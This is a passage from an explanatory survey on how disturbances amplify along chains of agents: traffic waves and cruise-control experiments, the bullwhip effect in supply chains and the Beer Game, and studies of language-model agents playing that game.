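Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of human variability in a model. In standard models, each driver has one preferred gap for each speed, and disturbances grow faster and faster towards the back of the line. When the researchers let each simulated driver's preferred time gap vary between 0.5 and 1.9 seconds, disturbances still grew, but their growth slowed towards the back, as it had in Hefei. In a simulated line of 600 such drivers, traffic was steady when the leader drove at 65 km/h, but jams became more frequent at lower speeds. Variation in a driver's preferred gap may therefore change how a jam builds up without preventing it.

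Lasting differences between cars are more promising. Korbmacher and Tordeux (2026), in *Breaking Behavioral Uniformity in Traffic Flow*, derived a condition for very slow disturbances to die away among cars on a ring. For their example controller with k1 = k2 = 0.2, the average of T² + 2T over all the cars must be at least 10, where T is a car's time gap in seconds. Because T is squared, one very long gap raises this average more than the same number of seconds spread evenly across the cars.

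If 20 such cars all keep the same time gap, each needs 2.32 seconds, or 46 seconds in total. If 19 of them keep 1.5 seconds, the remaining car needs about 9.1 seconds, and the total falls to under 38. Korbmacher and Tordeux proved that, under their condition, a single "buffer" car of this kind leaves the least empty road of any arrangement.

But at 100 km/h, a gap of 9.1 seconds is about 250 metres, which other drivers would soon fill. The condition also covers only the slowest disturbances. The formula for the amplification factor implies that a swing repeating every 21 seconds would still roughly triple over these 20 cars, because the buffer car cannot cancel all the amplification from the other 19. Korbmacher and Tordeux note that faster disturbances can remain unstable when cars differ. They tested their strategy in simulations with two other driving models, but nobody has yet shown that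 it works on a road. In the theory, variability does not always help, since differences in how strongly cars correct their distance can make a line less stable.

### One steady car on a ring

An earlier experiment had shown that one car can smooth the traffic around it. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated Sugiyama's test with 21 or 22 cars on a ring 260 metres around. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Stop-and-go waves formed in every experiment. The researchers then switched one car to a controller that drove at the average speed of the traffic and slowed only when the gap ahead became too short.

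In a stop-and-go wave, the car ahead is sometimes faster than average and sometimes slower. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time, while the gap in front of it grows and shrinks. The driver behind then has a nearly steady car to follow. Stern and colleagues tried three ways of holding a steady speed. In one, an automatic controller held a speed calculated by an outside observer, and in another, a trained driver did so using the pedals. In the third, a controller estimated the average from the car's own recent speed and needed no observer.

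The waves disappeared in all three. Fuel use fell by up to 40% and the number of cars passing a point rose by up to 15%, compared with the traffic in the waves. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes how the wave returned at the end of one run, when the controlled car went back to ordinary human driving. This is good evidence that the controlled car had removed the wave.

The experiment showed no loss of road capacity, but a ring makes that result easier to get, because nobody can change lanes into the gap ahead of the controlled car and every disturbance comes back around to it. The controlled car was one of 21, or just under 5% of the traffic, but on an open road a wave that forms far behind such a car never reaches it.

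### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, a highway that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The project put 100 controlled cars into rush-hour traffic, in what was then the largest experiment of this kind on an open highway. Cameras along the road recorded the path of every vehicle, including those outside the test.

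In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed the effect of one of the 100 cars, which ran their own controller. At each moment the controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. One keeps the car able to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, another brings it towards a target speed, and the third is based on a prediction of what the car ahead will do next. The target speed can come from a central server with data on traffic further down the road. Without that connection, the target is the average speed of the car ahead over about the length of one wave, plus a little if the gap grows too long.

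Speed variance was 50% lower in the 1.4 km of traffic behind this car than in the traffic ahead of it. Variance is a squared measure, so the typical speed swing was about 30% smaller. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the car, and oscillations reappeared at around 600 metres. This result comes from one car on one morning, and the traffic ahead and behind could differ for other reasons. Still, the lane with the controlled car also looked smoother than the lanes beside it.

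If cars in dense traffic are about 20 metres apart, 600 metres hold 30 of them. Keeping traffic smooth along a whole lane would then take one controlled car in every 30, or about 3%, the upper end of the share that Hayat and colleagues expected in the experiment. The controller needs little extra equipment, because it used the sensors already built into the cruise control of a Toyota Rav4, and the server connection is optional. The controlled car does take up more road space when traffic ahead speeds up, because it opens an extra gap. On four lanes, other drivers can move into that gap.

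The project aimed to make freeway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient, which is harder to establish than smoother speeds because the cameras could not measure fuel use. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the energy results depend heavily on models that calculate fuel use from a vehicle's movements. The researchers have tested these models against real cars running on rollers. Korbmacher and colleagues also report, without giving a figure, that a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) improved traffic flow and reduced stop-and-go waves in the same fleet.

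### Cars that broadcast their acceleration

The remaining remedy is *cooperative* adaptive cruise control, in which cars send one another their speed and acceleration by radio, so a car can start braking before its radar detects that the gap is shrinking. Korbmacher and colleagues describe the clearest test, which Milanés and Shladover reported in 2014. A line of four cars was string unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and became string stable when the cars switched to the cooperative kind.

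This is the only one of these remedies that lets cars follow each other more closely. In a 2010 field test, Bu and colleagues cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary systems. At 100 km/h, that is 17 metres instead of 31 to 61. A later design reached string stability at 0.1 seconds, or less than 3 metres at the same speed, but the test used only two real cars. Both designs kept some time gap, as the theory requires.

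For cruise control that relies on messages between cars, each participating car needs a radio and a shared message format, and some designs also need synchronised clocks. When the car ahead has no radio, a car has to fall back on ordinary cruise control. If 20% of cars have the system and mix at random, only 4% of all cars both have it and follow another car that does. Korbmacher and colleagues expect widespread use to require substantial changes to infrastructure and regulation, and they recommend improving ordinary controllers in the meantime.

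Such improvements need not take up more road. When Zheng and colleagues simulated their 20-car line, raising the automated cars' time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds made traffic steadier but lengthened the line from 251 to 282 metres. Raising k2 from 0.3 to 1 also made traffic steadier, and it shortened the line by about 5 metres. However, a higher k2 makes a car react more sharply to every change of speed ahead, and manufacturers seem to avoid that kind of ride.

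## The bullwhip effect in supply chains run by people

A supply chain is also a line of agents, but they pass orders along it. A shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each stage is called a *tier* and usually sees only the orders from the tier below. Orders tend to swing more widely the further they are from the final customer, which is called the *bullwhip effect*. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that parents bought nappies at a fairly steady rate while the orders reaching the company fluctuated widely. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes the same pattern at Hewlett-Packard, where resellers' orders for printers swung more than customers' purchases, and orders for the chips inside the printers swung even more.

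### The Beer Game

The Beer Game, an MIT exercise for management students, lets people produce the effect themselves. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive beer, fill orders from the tier below as far as their stock allows, and order more from the tier above, except for the factory player, who starts a new brew. A delivery arrives at least three weeks after the order, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins.

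Players know their own stock and past orders, and the orders they receive from the tier below. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players may not discuss their plans, but they can see one another's stock on the board.

Every tier starts with 12 cases, and 4 cases a week move through the chain. In week 5, customers begin to buy 8 cases a week and continue at that rate until the end.

Suppose the retailer wants to keep 12 cases in stock. Every week it orders what customers have just bought plus half of any shortfall from 12, rounded to whole cases, and each delivery arrives three weeks later.

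| Week | Delivered | Sold | Stock at end of week | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 13 | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| 12 | 11 | 8 | 20 | 4 |

In week 7 the shelves are empty, and the retailer orders 14 cases. But 22 cases are already on their way, 6 more than customers will buy in the two weeks it takes them to arrive. By week 12 the retailer has 20 cases in stock and orders only half of what it sells.

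This retailer is locally stable, since the swings shrink and the stock settles near 12 cases. The swings would grow if it ordered more than about 62% of the shortfall each week. Yet its orders rose by 10 cases when sales rose by 4, an amplification factor of 2.5. If the wholesaler follows the same rule a week later, its orders peak at 26 cases, and by then it owes the retailer 12 cases. In a real game, that shortage would delay the retailer's deliveries and prompt even larger orders.

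A retailer that counts the beer on order can avoid this. It keeps the total in stock and on order at 24 cases by ordering exactly what it has just sold. From week 5 it orders 8 cases a week. Its stock falls to zero by week 7 and stays there, so it would want a somewhat larger total if sales were less steady.

### What the players did

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a much-cited article in 1989, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including MIT students and senior executives of a computer company. Sterman had records of 48 games but dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors, so the sample slightly favoured players who had understood the game best.

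Customer demand rose by 4 cases a week, but factory orders rose seven times as much, by 28 cases, to a peak of 32 on average. Players ran up backlogs of about 35 cases and, a few weeks later, stocks of about 40. Teams paid ten times what a simple ordering rule would have cost them with the same information.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · beer on order)

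Here α is the share of the shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The retailer in the table has α = 0.5 and β = 0. The fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average. The mean value of β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took into account more than two-thirds of their beer on order. Sterman compares ignoring the beer on order to ordering another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived.

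Two factory players show how much ordering habits matter. One ignored the beer already in production and tried to make up 65% of the shortfall each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50, an increase 2.9 times as large. The other player counted all the beer in production and tried to make up only 35% of the shortfall each week. That player's distributor ordered far more erratically, with orders of up to 50 cases, but the swing in the factory's orders was 15% smaller than the swing in the distributor's.

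After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and many were shocked to learn that demand had changed only once. They had assumed the swings came from outside and usually suggested forecasting demand better, though even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped a player who forgot what was on order.

Sterman found that the rule produced the lowest costs with α = 1, β = 1 and a demand forecast that never changes. It follows from the rule that, with these settings, each tier orders exactly what the tier below has just ordered, so the amplification factor is 1.

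### Four causes that need no mistake

Lee and colleagues start from the same rule and show that it is best for a firm under four conditions: past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier always delivers in full after a fixed delay, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the price never changes. When they drop any one of these conditions, a firm that minimises its own costs without error passes on larger swings than it receives.

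*Forecasting.* If high sales tend to follow high sales, a busy week is a good reason to hold more stock. The shop therefore orders what it sold plus something extra, and after a slow week it cuts its order by more than sales fell. Suppose half of any departure from average sales carries over into the next week. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the variance of orders is then 1.75 times the variance of sales if deliveries are immediate. If deliveries take two weeks, it is 2.64 times, which means the swings in orders are about 1.6 times as large as the swings in sales. The wholesaler then forecasts from the shop's orders, mistakes the extra for demand and adds its own extra.

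Firms order in batches because each order requires paperwork and a half-empty truck costs as much to drive as a full one. For example, 20 shops might each sell about 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order once in a five-day week. If they spread their orders evenly over the week, the supplier's daily total averages 200 cases with a standard deviation of about 13, the same as total sales. The standard deviation rises to 90 if each shop picks its day at random, and to 400 if they all order on Monday. Such correlated behaviour can have a cause as trivial as a shared calendar, as when some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week. Procter & Gamble reduced the problem by giving its customers regular delivery slots.

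Price changes can cause the bullwhip effect because shops stock up during a discount and then order little until the stock runs down. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a shop restocks to 100 units at the low price but only to 30 at the normal one, so after a discount it orders nothing for three periods while its customers buy as usual. One remedy is a constant low price, though several grocery chains resisted this. Another is for the shop to buy a large quantity at a discount and take delivery in equal instalments.

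When goods run short, many suppliers ration them in proportion to orders. Suppose two shops each need 100 cases and the factory has 150. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50. So both order 200, each still gets 75, and the factory receives orders for twice the real demand. General Motors avoided this by allocating scarce cars according to dealers' past sales. Hewlett-Packard and Sun used contracts that let a buyer revise its first forecast by at most 30% and its second by at most 15%, after which the order was binding.

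### Mistakes or good reasons?

The two accounts imply different remedies. A company should train its managers if the swings come from players misjudging delays, but if they come from sensible responses to prices, delays and shortages, training will do little, and the company should change the contracts and the flow of information.

The Beer Game rules out three of Lee and colleagues' causes, leaving only forecasting. Orders have no fixed cost, the price never changes, and each supplier has a single customer, so customers don't compete for supply. Lee and colleagues agree, from playing the game themselves, that players lose track of what they have ordered. But they point out that players know nothing about the pattern of demand, so reading a trend into a large order may be quite reasonable.

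Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether misjudgement alone could cause the effect. They told every player the distribution of customer demand, so players had no reason to infer it from the orders they received. Orders still varied more at each tier further from the customer. In a second experiment, players could also see one another's stock, which reduced the effect only somewhat. Misjudgement is therefore enough to cause the effect, though Lee and colleagues' proofs show that it can also occur when everyone's judgement is perfect.

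Practice may correct the misjudgement. Fu and Gonzalez found in two experiments that players improved significantly with repeated play, although Sterman had expected them to learn little from experience as long as they blamed the customers.

Sterman also doubted that real managers forget their own orders. In his view, the neglect happens at the level of a whole industry. Each developer knows exactly which office blocks it is building but not which ones its competitors have started, so together they can build far too many.

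### How much a simple forecast amplifies

In the book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculate the amplification for a common, simple method, a result they published in 2000. A shop forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last p weeks' sales and keeps L times that forecast in stock or on order. L is the delivery time in weeks, counted so that L = 1 means overnight delivery.

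Every week the shop orders what it has just sold plus any change in its target. The newest week enters the average and the oldest drops out, so

order = newest + (L/p) · (newest − oldest)

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances add, and the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 5, this is 2.12. The shop amplifies swings that repeat every 10 weeks the most, by 80%, and shrinks none, so a chain of such shops is not string stable.

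The formula is exact if the shop's target is a plain multiple of its forecast. If the shop also adjusts a safety stock to its recent forecast errors, the formula gives a lower bound. The formula assumes that the shop can return surplus goods for free, so orders can be negative. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations.

The assumption that average demand never changes is more awkward, because the best forecast then never changes either, and the shop would do better to stop updating it. The shop keeps updating because it can't know that average demand is constant, and this makes its orders vary more than its sales. A retailer who looks for a trend in sales amplifies the variation even more, whether or not there is a trend.

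The next table extends the calculation to several tiers, all with L = 2 and p = 5. Each number is the variance of the top tier's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

| Tiers | No sharing, lower bound | No sharing, exact | Every tier sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

Chen and colleagues' lower bound is the product of the individual tiers' factors. The exact figure comes from applying the order equation three times, and it is higher because the tiers' corrections coincide. Five weeks after a jump in sales, the jump drops out of the shop's average and the shop's order dips. The dip reaches the wholesaler just as the earlier jump drops out of the wholesaler's average, and both reduce the wholesaler's next order.

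Suppose customers buy 5 extra cases in a single week. The shop's forecast rises by 1 case and its target by 2, so it orders 7 extra. If the tiers don't share sales data, the wholesaler sees an increase of 7, raises its own target by 2.8 and orders 9.8 extra, and the distributor orders 13.7. If all three can see that customers bought only 5 extra, each raises its target by 2, and the extra orders are 7, 9 and 11. Sharing stops each tier from treating the stock-building of the tier below as demand. But each tier still has to fill the order it receives and add stock to cover its own delay, so the swings grow even when every tier uses the same data, forecast and ordering policy.

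Lee and colleagues therefore go further and recommend letting a single firm forecast and order for several tiers, as Procter & Gamble did with nappies for Wal-Mart. Shorter delivery times and a longer average also help. Raising p from 5 to 20 cuts one tier's ratio from 2.12 to 1.22, but the shop then takes months to recognise a real change in demand. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight, produces a ratio of 2.87, compared with 2.12 for a five-week average with equally accurate forecasts.

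### What company data show

Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007), in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for the effect in US industry data and mostly did not find it. In wholesale industries, the inflow of goods varied more than sales, but this was not generally true of retail industries, nor of most manufacturing industries. Demand for manufacturers' goods was not much more volatile than demand in shops, although the theory alone would predict a large difference.

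Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied more than 4,000 listed US firms between 1974 and 2008 and found that 65% of them amplified variability in demand. The variance of a firm's orders exceeded that of its demand by a mean of 15.8% and a median of 6.7%.

Seasonal demand explains part of the difference. A toy maker expects high sales in December and spreads production over the year, so its output varies less than its sales even if it overreacts to every surprise. Cachon and colleagues found that 39 of 75 industries amplified swings in demand when the data included seasonal variation, and 61 did when it was removed.

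Adding firms together gives seasonal swings even more weight, because toy makers all see demand peak in December, while their surprises differ. Suppose a firm's demand has a variance of 100, of which 20 is seasonal and 80 comes from surprises. If the firm halves the seasonal variance and increases the surprise variance by half, its orders have a variance of 10 + 120 = 130. Across 100 such firms with the same seasonal pattern and independent surprises, the seasonal variance grows 10,000-fold and the surprise variance only 100-fold. The variance is then 208,000 for the industry's total demand and 112,000 for its total orders, so the industry seems to smooth demand even though every firm amplifies it.

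Bray and Mendelson found this pattern in their own data. As they grouped firms into broader industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally to slightly below zero.

Seasonally adjusted firm-level figures are the better guide to stability, since swings that everyone expects cause little disturbance. By that measure, average amplification rises to 19.6%. But the two studies agree about retail. Even at the firm level, Bray and Mendelson found no average amplification among retailers, and general stores such as department stores smoothed demand considerably.

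The amplification in company accounts is also far weaker than in the Beer Game. The variance of the players' orders grew 5.5-fold over the three steps from retailer to factory, or about 77% a step, compared with 15.8% for the average firm. One likely reason is that players can order 50 cases one week and none the next for free, while a real factory pays for overtime and idle machines. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a firm amplifies only if the cost of misjudging its stock is high enough relative to the cost of changing its output. Some of the effect may also be missing from the accounts, because they are quarterly, combine all of a firm's products and show production instead of orders. The average is a poor guide to any one firm, because about a third did not amplify at all and the spread between firms was nearly three times the mean.

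Average amplification fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. Bray and Mendelson chose 1995 as the dividing line because information technology became much cheaper around then, but the timing alone doesn't prove that cheaper technology caused the fall. Their most striking case is Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery and began sharing sales data and order forecasts with its suppliers in 2000. Its amplification of non-seasonal swings fell from about 80% of the variance of demand to about 3%. Caterpillar also promised not to change an order for three months after placing it, but the press didn't report this until 2010, after the data end, so the promise may not have contributed to the fall.

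The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger disturbance. *Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries* (2025), by Saricioglu and two co-authors, found that the pandemic significantly increased amplification in US manufacturing, wholesale and retail data, though by different amounts in different industries. The paper suggests that how strongly a supply chain responds to the same shock depends on its structure. These are again industry figures, so some of the increase may come from adding firms together. In normal times, firms' surprises largely cancel in the totals, but the pandemic surprised whole industries at once. Amplification that had always existed inside firms would then have become visible in the totals, even if no manager reacted more strongly than before.

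## Language-model agents running a supply chain

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language-model agents play all four roles in the Beer Game, using the same model for each. Every week of the game, each agent receives its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, its last order and its last delivery, then chooses how many cases to order. The researchers compared the agents' results with the scores of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played the game in teams.

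The best agent set-up cost 67% less than the student teams. In 2026 the researchers extended the experiment and raised the saving to 80%, with average costs over 20 weeks of $652 against the students' $3,207. The winning agents ran on a small Alibaba model. The researchers call it Qwen-3 4B, but one of their tables lists an older model, Qwen2.5 3B. The agents had a spending limit and could see what customers were buying.

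The 80% saving is partly due to a few student teams with very high costs, which raised the average. The 11 teams in the benchmark paid between $696 and $8,785, with a median of $1,735. Measured against the median, the saving is 62%, and the best student team came within $44 of the agents' cost. The researchers left out a twelfth team, which had costs of $208,920. Without a spending limit or extra information, two better-known models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, averaged $2,142 and $2,080, less than the average student team but more than the median one.

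### The same game, 30 times

The researchers then ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model under the same conditions. In every run, customer demand made the game's usual jump in week 5, and the agents had the same instructions.

| Players | Average cost | Standard deviation | Same, as share of average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $1,772 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $2,103 | 52% | $8,912 |
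| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $406 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Six student teams | $6,239 | $5,598 | 90% | $14,755 |

The student figures are calculated from the six scores that the researchers list, although the researchers give the average as $6,739. The students' costs varied even more than the agents' did, but each student score came from a different team, whereas each agent row shows repeated runs of a single system. Those runs vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A firm that handed its ordering to GPT-5 mini might pay $3,900 or more than twice that under the same market conditions.

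### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect is about how much orders vary from week to week. The researchers asked how much the order for one particular week varies from run to run, and whether that variation grows along the chain. For tier k in week t, they take the ratio

Ψ = variance of tier k's order across runs / variance of the order of the tier below across runs

If Ψ is above 1, the chain has an *agent bullwhip*. The term also covers growth over time, when a tier's orders differ more between runs in one week than in the week before. Ψ is the square of an amplification factor, except that the disturbance is the agents' own inconsistency. The variance of customer purchases can't be the denominator of Ψ because customers buy the same amount in every run, which makes that variance zero.

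With Qwen-3 4B, the variation grew in both ways. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, so a tester who watched only the retailer would have called the model reliable. The wholesaler's orders differed more, and the distributor's and factory's orders differed much more, although all four agents ran on the same model.

If customer demand is also random, the total variance of an order splits into two parts:

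total variance = variance of the average order across demand patterns + average variance across runs with the same demand pattern

The first part is *demand-driven*: orders respond to weekly changes in the number of customers. The second is *decision-driven*, and it would be zero if orders followed a fixed formula. To isolate the second part, one test had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. Orders still differed between runs, and the differences still grew over time and further up the chain. Most of the classical remedies, such as smoother forecasts, address only the first part.

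### How one extra case stops the factory

A small difference in one order can grow even under a simple ordering rule. Suppose customers buy 8 cases a week, every tier has 12 in stock, and every agent follows the retailer's rule from the previous section, ordering what it just sold plus half of any shortfall from 12 and ignoring what is already on order. The retailer orders 8 cases in week 1 of the first run and 9 in week 1 of the second. The table compares the second run with the first over the following weeks, allowing fractions of a case.

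| Tier | Largest increase by week 9 | Largest decrease by week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 1 (week 1) | 0.5 (weeks 4 to 6) |
| Wholesaler | 1.5 (week 2) | 2 (week 7) |
| Distributor | 2.25 (week 3) | 5.75 (week 8) |
| Factory | 4.5 (week 6) | 8, so it brews nothing (week 9) |

The wholesaler ships the extra case at once, finds its stock one short, and orders 1.5 cases extra. The replacement beer takes three weeks to arrive, so the shortfall remains and the wholesaler orders extra again in weeks 3 and 4. The extra beer then arrives just as the retailer is cutting its orders to get rid of its surplus case. The wholesaler now has too much beer and cuts its orders more than the retailer did. The distributor and the factory repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Nobody runs out of beer in this example, but a backlog would make the swings even larger.

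The researchers' own model adds a fresh error at every tier. Each agent orders enough to reach a target, and the target follows a smoothed forecast but is off by a random amount each week. If the target is one case too high this week, the agent orders one too many now and one too few next week, so an error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the variance of its orders. Each further tier multiplies this by at least

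Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where λ is the weight of the newest week in the forecast and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the target covers. This is the exponential-smoothing ratio from the previous section, and it is 2.87 when θ is 2 and λ is one third. If every agent's target is off by a standard deviation of one case, the retailer's orders then vary between runs by 1.4 cases, and those of the tiers above by at least 2.8, 4.9 and 8.4.

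A very steady forecast brings Γ close to 1, but the four agents' errors still add up to about 2.8 cases at the factory. The model assumes that errors are independent across weeks and tiers, which may not be true of four copies of one language model.

### Why majority votes failed

A standard way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 10 answers per order, and then with 100, orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders still appeared. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

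They conclude that the problem is the model's ordering policy, which overreacts to a backlog and neglects the beer already on order, and that a hundred answers can all repeat the same bad reasoning. This seems to explain why the orders were poor, but it can't fully explain why they differed. If the vote always produced the same order in the same situation, all 30 runs would be identical, since nothing else in the game is random. So the vote must sometimes have produced different orders in the same situation. That could happen if the model were almost evenly split between, say, 8 cases and 20, because then even 100 answers would not reliably give the same winner. Even a small difference in the order could be enough, given the effect of a single case in the example above.

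### A budget and one extra number

Other remedies worked better. The next table gives average costs over 20 weeks.

| Model | No help | Budget | Current customer demand | Both | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | – | $3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $1,596 | $2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,063 | $1,758 |
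| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | $678 | $652 | $1,236 |

The budget is a hard limit on spending. Long and colleagues describe it as a brake on panic buying because an agent that has run out of beer can't pay for the huge order it wants to place, so that order never reaches the tier above. In the 25-week game, the budget lowered Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The standard deviation of the cost fell from 26% of the average to 12%.

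However, the researchers set the budget at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real firm would have to guess. If it guessed too high, the budget would barely constrain the agents, and if it guessed too low, they couldn't respond when customer demand really rose.

In the information remedy, a central program sent every agent the amount customers had bought that week, which helped all four models. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini much more, cutting costs to 69% below the no-help level, but the stronger models did worse with the longer report than with the single number. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

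The last column shows how fragile these results are. The researchers changed the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same. By their own figures, costs then rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, and fell by 15% for Llama, yet they call the effect on the stronger models negligible.

### Training one model for all four tiers

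The researchers also trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself. At each training step, the model played several complete games. The training software compared each decision with those made by the same tier in the same week of the other games, then adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. Demand in training was random, with averages of 5 to 20 cases a week, so the model was not simply memorising the standard game the researchers later tested it on.

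| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Untrained, with budget | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Trained on all four tiers | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

After training, differences between runs nearly vanished at every tier, and no agent ordered 100 cases or more. Adding the budget to the trained model improved results only slightly. The budget alone made the untrained model about as consistent, so the main advantage of training over the budget was lower cost.

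In a second version of the training, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the four tiers to reduce that tier's own costs. Orders became slightly more consistent, but some were still extreme, and the whole chain cost more to run than with the untrained model.

The successful version differed in having one model learn from the experience of all four tiers, rather than in giving the agents a shared goal. The researchers stress the value of system-wide feedback, and they tried rewarding the shared model both for the whole chain's cost and for each agent's own cost. The best results, which are the ones in the table, came from using the agent's own cost from the current week to the end of the game. Sharing a model may help because it moves every tier to the same ordering rule at the same time, whereas four separate models each have to adapt to three others that keep changing. Training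 the shared model still requires someone to collect cost data from every tier, which independent firms may not want to hand over.

### Compared with people

Other teams have run the game with language models and also found amplification. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran each set-up 32 times, for 20 weeks each time, with random demand of 0 to 8 cases a week. They tested two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two *reasoning models*, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. When the same model ran all four tiers, the variance of orders grew by 74 to 82% along the chain.

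Like Sterman's players, the agents in every set-up gave beer on order less weight than beer in stock. A simple formula that counts incoming shipments produced no significant amplification under the same conditions, so amplification is not inevitable in the game.

On average, the agents' orders varied far less than people's. The mean variance was between 29 and 58 for the four models, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human players. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 for the people. A typical human team was only a little more erratic than a typical team of agents, and most of the gap in the means came from a few human teams that placed very large orders.

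*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in 11 older models without reasoning that were given Croson and Donohue's experiment. For the model examined most closely, more than 70% of the difference from human data came from the spread of orders. This matters for stress tests that use agents in place of people, because those tests are meant to examine rare, extreme orders.

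Letting agents see one another's stock had different effects in different studies. It reduced the variance of orders for all four models that Jiang and colleagues tested, but for only two of the 11 that Zhang and colleagues tested, and Long's team found that it often did harm. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference. When agents could see the whole chain, Jiang's team also told them to make "globally optimal decisions", and when they couldn't, the team told them to rely on their own situation. The comparison therefore changed the agents' goals as well as their information.

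Shared data can also produce a new fault. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), by Zhao, Xie and colleagues, shared data cut an older Qwen model's amplification factors from 13.78 to 4.45 and from 23.07 to 10.73, but GPT-4o began to copy its partners' orders.

### A better agent in a worse chain

*AIM-Bench* also gives the clearest case of a model that does well alone and badly in a chain. Besides the Beer Game, it includes a one-person problem in which a shopkeeper orders goods for a single day and throws away whatever is left. People tend to order too close to average demand. Of the five models, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was free of this bias. In the Beer Game, the same model had the highest amplification factors of all, 19.22 and 28.61, while Sterman's players averaged about 1.3 per step. Factors as high as Gemini's can arise partly because orders from the tier below hardly vary, so they don't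 mean that its orders were 20 times as erratic as a person's. Still, anyone who chose a model by its result on the one-person problem would have chosen the wrong one for the Beer Game, because the one-person problem has none of the delivery delays and backlogs that make the Beer Game hard.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly by upgrading one agent at a time. When they put a reasoning model at the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, that agent's own costs fell, but the whole chain's costs rose and orders varied more. A single upgrade helped a little only at the retailer, which sees real customer demand. Their explanation is that a stronger model further up the chain reasons more carefully about orders that are already distorted, and so responds more forcefully to the distortion. This pattern disappeared when all the agents could see one another's stock.

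*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), by Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, varied how independently agents could act in a simulated Beer Game. More autonomy helped the tiers near the factory and hurt those near the customer, though its overall link with cost was weak.

### How far better models help

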